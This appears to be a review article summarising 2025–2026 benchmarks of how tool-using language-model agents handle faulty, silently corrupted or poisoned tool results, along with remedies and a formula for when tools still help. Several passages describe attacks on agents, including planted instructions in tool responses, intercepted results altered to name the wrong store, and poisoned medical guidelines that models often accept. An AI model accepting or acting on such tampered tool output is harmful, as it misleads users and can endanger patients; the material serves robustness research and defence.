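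The team then used GPT-5 to look for flaws in solutions whose final answer was correct. With code available, logic errors became more common in all seven models, while algebra and arithmetic errors became less common in four. Models sometimes checked many cases numerically and treated the result as a proof. Most of the changes were only a few percentage points, and they depend on GPT-5's judgment. But testing cases instead of working out why an answer is right could be risky when a small change to the question creates an exception that the tested cases miss.

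Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a source of hints. GPT-5, acting as a judge, then preferred GPT-4.1's reasoning more often, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it achieved without code. Further training improved the reasoning on most measures and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%.

### Asking several agents

An agent can also check an answer by asking other agents. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *More Agents Helps but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, asking the same model each mathematics question up to 25 times and taking the most common answer. They call each run an agent, although the runs did not use tools. The questions were either unaltered or contained stray punctuation or typos.

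Accuracy, averaged over six open models and all versions of the questions, rose from 65.8% with one run to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five runs. But the gap between clean and altered questions remained. With real spelling mistakes taken from Wikipedia, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 74.0% with one run and 82.0% with 20, while its score on clean questions rose from 80.0% to 88.0%, so the gap stayed at six points. For Llama 3.1, the gap grew from 7.4 to 10.2 points.

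Voting removes mistakes that differ from run to run, but not a misreading that most runs share. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and an alteration lowers this to 40%. If the wrong answers all agree, a majority vote over 25 independent runs is right about 98% of the time on the original and 15% on the altered version, so voting increases the drop from 30 points to 83. If the model is still right more than half the time after the alteration, voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the gap between original and altered questions remains. Alavi and colleagues suggest testing agents with tools or separate checkers next.

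Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and science, where an interpreter's result is exact. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) uses 15,456 altered tasks to test agents that call a wider range of programs. In its tests, agents that did very well on unaltered tasks often failed on altered ones, and the losses were especially large when the alteration affected what the tool returned.

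## Do agents notice when a tool's answer is wrong?

The comparisons with a code interpreter assumed that the interpreter worked. But tools time out, change without notice and sometimes return wrong results, even when no attacker is involved. A tool makes an agent more resilient only if the tool's results are correct or the agent notices when they aren't. For example, if a shop has 7 boxes of pens and an agent looks up the stock, the agent knows something is wrong when the stock tool returns an error message, but a result of 9 looks normal.

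### Failures that come with an error message

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 short tasks in 22 ways, most of them based on faults that developers had reported in real agent software. They tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They take their terms from the mathematics of decision-making, in which an agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action, which earns a reward and changes the state of the world (a transition).

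| Term | What the team changed | Typical loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos or rewording in the question or the tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or a similar function | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | Misleading names and notes about what tools cost or how fast they are | About 40 |
| Transition | An error message, such as a timeout, in reply to the first tool call | About 30 |

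The small loss for observations means that typos and rewording rarely led to a wrong tool call, which supports the argument that tools limit how much a question's wording affects its answer. It doesn't show that agents can withstand false results, because none of these changes made a tool return one. With only 199 original tasks, each model's loss is uncertain by about seven points either way.

The reward changes did the most damage because models chose tools by their names. They often picked a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost.

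After an error message, a model earned credit only if it retried with a correct call. One model with 3 billion parameters failed to do so 808 times. In 53% of these cases it made a wrong call, and in the other 47% it made no call, often telling the user to try again later. That reply is unhelpful but harmless, so part of the 30-point loss comes from unfinished tasks rather than wrong answers. Larger models did not reliably recover better. In one family, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 30 points after an error message, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 40.

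Training narrowed the gap. Robotics developers often vary the lighting, friction and other conditions during training so that a robot can cope with conditions it hasn't met. Zhou and colleagues did the same for tools in a method called ToolRL-DR. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tasks with altered questions, tool lists and tool notes. The model lost 33 points from reward changes, compared with 45 for a model trained the same way on unaltered tasks. After error messages, it lost 23.1 points rather than 31.5, a reduction of about 27%, although its training included no error messages. It gave up less often, which explains some of the improvement. The team has not yet tried the method on larger models.

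### Partial, false and missing results

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in tools with faults in users' instructions, such as contradictions and irrelevant details. The tool faults included failed calls, incomplete answers, false information and large amounts of useless text. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Tool faults typically lowered accuracy by 20% to 30%, and user faults by about 10%. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a confused user meant, but it can't work out the state of the world without information from its tools.

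The difference between the effects of tool faults and user faults depends on the benchmark. In a set of customer service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with tool faults and to 72% with user faults. On VitaBench, a set of tasks such as ordering deliveries, it fell from 53% to 45% with either kind, and the other models also had similar drops from both kinds. The faults were harsher than everyday ones because the team tuned the program that wrote them to lower a strong reference model's success as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

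Failed calls did the most damage, while incomplete answers and useless text did less. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models were no more robust and tended to invent explanations for the faults instead of ignoring them. But in the customer service tasks, six of the eight models they tested both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their accuracy to tool faults when they reasoned.

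### Silent errors

Agents notice an error message much more often than a false value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, such as trading shares or booking travel. Some faults produced an error message. Others silently changed the tool's result, for instance by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

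Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a silent change. But they also reported one in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling two of the models to briefly check every result, but this made no measurable difference.

Reasoning did not help here either. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their plans 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion, and the study counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

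Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured whether agents then finish the job. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each chain several tools, many with alternatives that could do the same work. Faults either come with an error message or are silent, and either affect one call or persist across calls. The table gives the share of tasks completed. Where there are two figures, the second is for agents given a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover.

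| Model | No fault | Error message, one call | Error message, lasting | Silent, one call | Silent, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |

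With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered almost completely from a single error message, but a single silent fault still cut its success rate by nearly two-thirds. Across all nine models, agents with the warning recovered from silent faults about 37 percentage points less often than from faults with an error message. The warning helped more than Kraishan's one-line instruction, perhaps because it was more specific, but it barely improved how MiniMax-M2.7 handled silent faults.

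Model size seems to matter more for ordinary tasks than for recovery. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in ordinary task success but only a 5-point rise in recovery. These estimates are rough because they come from only six models, built by several developers.

ToolMaze may also make agents look somewhat worse than they are. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The benchmark's software ran only the first call but kept the whole reply in the model's history, so the model could later treat the other calls as if they had run. This could have lowered scores both with and without faults, so it probably doesn't explain most of the difference between them.

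### Mistakes in the agent's own calls

A tool can also return a true answer to the wrong question. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested nine models at each stage of a tool call: reading the tool's documentation, making the call and handling the response. Removing the documentation lowered GPT-4o's performance by only 2.5 percentage points and the largest Qwen2.5 model's by 5.1. When testing how models handled the response, the team used planted instructions.

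For the middle stage, they inserted a mistaken call into the agent's history and checked whether the agent corrected it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing when the call used the wrong tool, but lost 13.0 points when it contained a wrong value, such as a wrong date. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 13.6 points from wrong values, so a model ten times as large was hardly better at correcting them. A wrong value often produces a normal-looking response, which the agents tended to accept. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points, which suggests the weakness is not universal even among these older models.

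### Corrupted results in data analysis

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents that answer questions about small data tables. In one task, the agent must find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B with $450,000, but software between the agent and its tool changes the result to Store A with $450,000. The table itself is unchanged, so the agent could find the mistake by checking the rows.

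The team ran 118 such tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Success rates were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.92 without corruption, and fell to 0.67, 0.59 and 0.66 with it. Only 74% to 86% of the runs received a corrupted result, because some agents never called the affected tool, so the drop among affected runs was probably larger. The drop also varied by model. In one framework, corrupted numbers cut the success rate from 1.00 to 0.32 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 1.00 to 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

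Tao and Yin then compared ways to recover, using Claude Haiku 4.5. With a single attempt, its success rate under corruption was 0.89. Telling a second run to check the first answer against the data raised this only to 0.90, and adding a list of things to check raised it to 0.97. Running the whole task again and taking the second answer achieved 1.00, because only the first result was corrupted and the second run could see the true data. Rerunning may not actually be better than explicit checking, since people who rescored 20 of the tasks gave both methods a perfect score.

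A further experiment isolated the effect of the evidence by giving an agent that had received false results a second chance at 24 questions about public data. The agent either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work. When it received true results this time, it was right in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews. When it received the same false results again, it was wrong every time with both methods.

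Even careful checking can therefore fail. In 101 of the 1,572 runs where later results could also be corrupted, the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. The tables had at most a dozen or so rows, which makes checking far easier than in a company's database.

### When two sources disagree

A second source exposes a false result only if the agent notices that the two disagree and can tell which to believe. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, 21 models chose between an authentic medical guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful or misleading change.

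The models chose the altered guideline in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to pick whichever excerpt came first, doing so 72.7% of the time. As a result, they were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic excerpt came first and 36.7% when it came second. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent.

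The most dangerous changes were among the hardest to detect. Models chose the altered guideline 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning and 54.2% when it gave a wrong dose, but only 11.9% when it was labeled as out of date. These figures are approximate, because the counts for each type of change add up to about 12,000 decisions, more than the study's total.

The three reasoning models chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. None of the models had real tools, so they could not look up the original guideline. They also could not decline to choose. A well-designed medical agent should be able to do both. The study therefore measures whether a model can recognise a false document by reading it, not how often a working medical agent would be misled.

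### What helps

The simplest remedy is to run the calculation or search again. This works when the fault affects only one call, as in Tao and Yin's comparison, but a tool with a lasting fault will return the same false result again. Rerunning also takes longer, with their agents needing about 36 seconds on average for two runs and 17 for one.

A range check is a rule in ordinary software that rejects impossible values, such as a stock of −3 boxes. It takes little computation and works even if the model doesn't notice the error, but it can't detect a wrong value that is plausible. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, lists several kinds of silent error that would often pass such a check: a product that closely resembles the right one, a changed detail in a customer's profile, a shifted number and an out-of-date value. The swapped store names would also pass, because $450,000 is a plausible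 revenue. Software that limits what an agent may do wouldn't help either, since reporting the wrong store is a permitted action.

Only an independent second source can expose errors of this kind. Suppose each of two sources is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 9.5% of questions and both be wrong on only 0.25%. If both copy the same database, an error in it will appear in both, and comparing them won't reveal it. Ordinary software should do the comparison where possible, because models often described different guidelines as equivalent. When the sources disagree, the agent can consult a third one or ask a person.

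The agent also needs a description of the problem that it can act on. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks each tool result against properties it should have. If a result fails, the software attaches a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1% on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, though most tasks still failed.

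Such notes are not yet standard. *Same Error, Different Recovery* examined several popular programs that run models or pass messages to them, and found that none adds a note to a failed tool result. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific research tools, recommends keeping a tool's known limits visible to the agent and in its final output.

### The same tasks with and without tools

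None of these studies shows whether an agent with imperfect tools does better than the same model without tools. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came close to showing this. It gave six models mathematics problems with the right tools, the right tools mixed with irrelevant ones, or only irrelevant tools, and also included tests without tools. GPT-5 scored between 99.0% and 99.2% with all three sets of tools, mostly because it hardly ever called one. Claude 4.6 called a tool on 66% of problems when it had the right ones but on 15% when it had only irrelevant ones, and its accuracy stayed near 98%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 49.8%.

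Recent models can apparently ignore useless tools when they can solve the problem themselves. But the tools in this test never returned false results, and a model can't work out a bank balance or today's stock without a tool.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare one model's scores on original and altered tasks, with and without tools, and make the tools err at a known rate. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) already uses simulated tools that fail with set probabilities. The model should be able to solve the tasks sometimes without tools, or there would be nothing to compare.

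Let A₀ be the agent's accuracy when the tool's results are true, A₁ its accuracy when they are false, and N the model's accuracy without tools. If a share q of tasks involves a false result, the agent's accuracy is

(1 − q)A₀ + qA₁,

and the tool helps as long as q is below (A₀ − N)/(A₀ − A₁). Suppose a model scores 80% without tools, 95% with true results and 30% with false ones. The tool then helps if fewer than about 23% of tasks involve a false result. If rewording the questions lowers the score without tools to 60% but the score with true results only to 90%, the limit rises to 50%, so the tool is worth more on the altered questions.

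Measuring A₀ and A₁ separately is also more efficient than mixing in errors at a realistic rate. At a 5% error rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would include only 50 with a false result, too few to measure A₁ precisely. However, an agent may become less likely to accept a tool's results after encountering several errors, so researchers should check the prediction at a few actual error rates.

The limit applies to whole tasks, and long tasks use many tool results. If a task needs 20 tool calls and any false result makes it fail, a limit of 23% per task allows an error rate of only about 1.3% per call.
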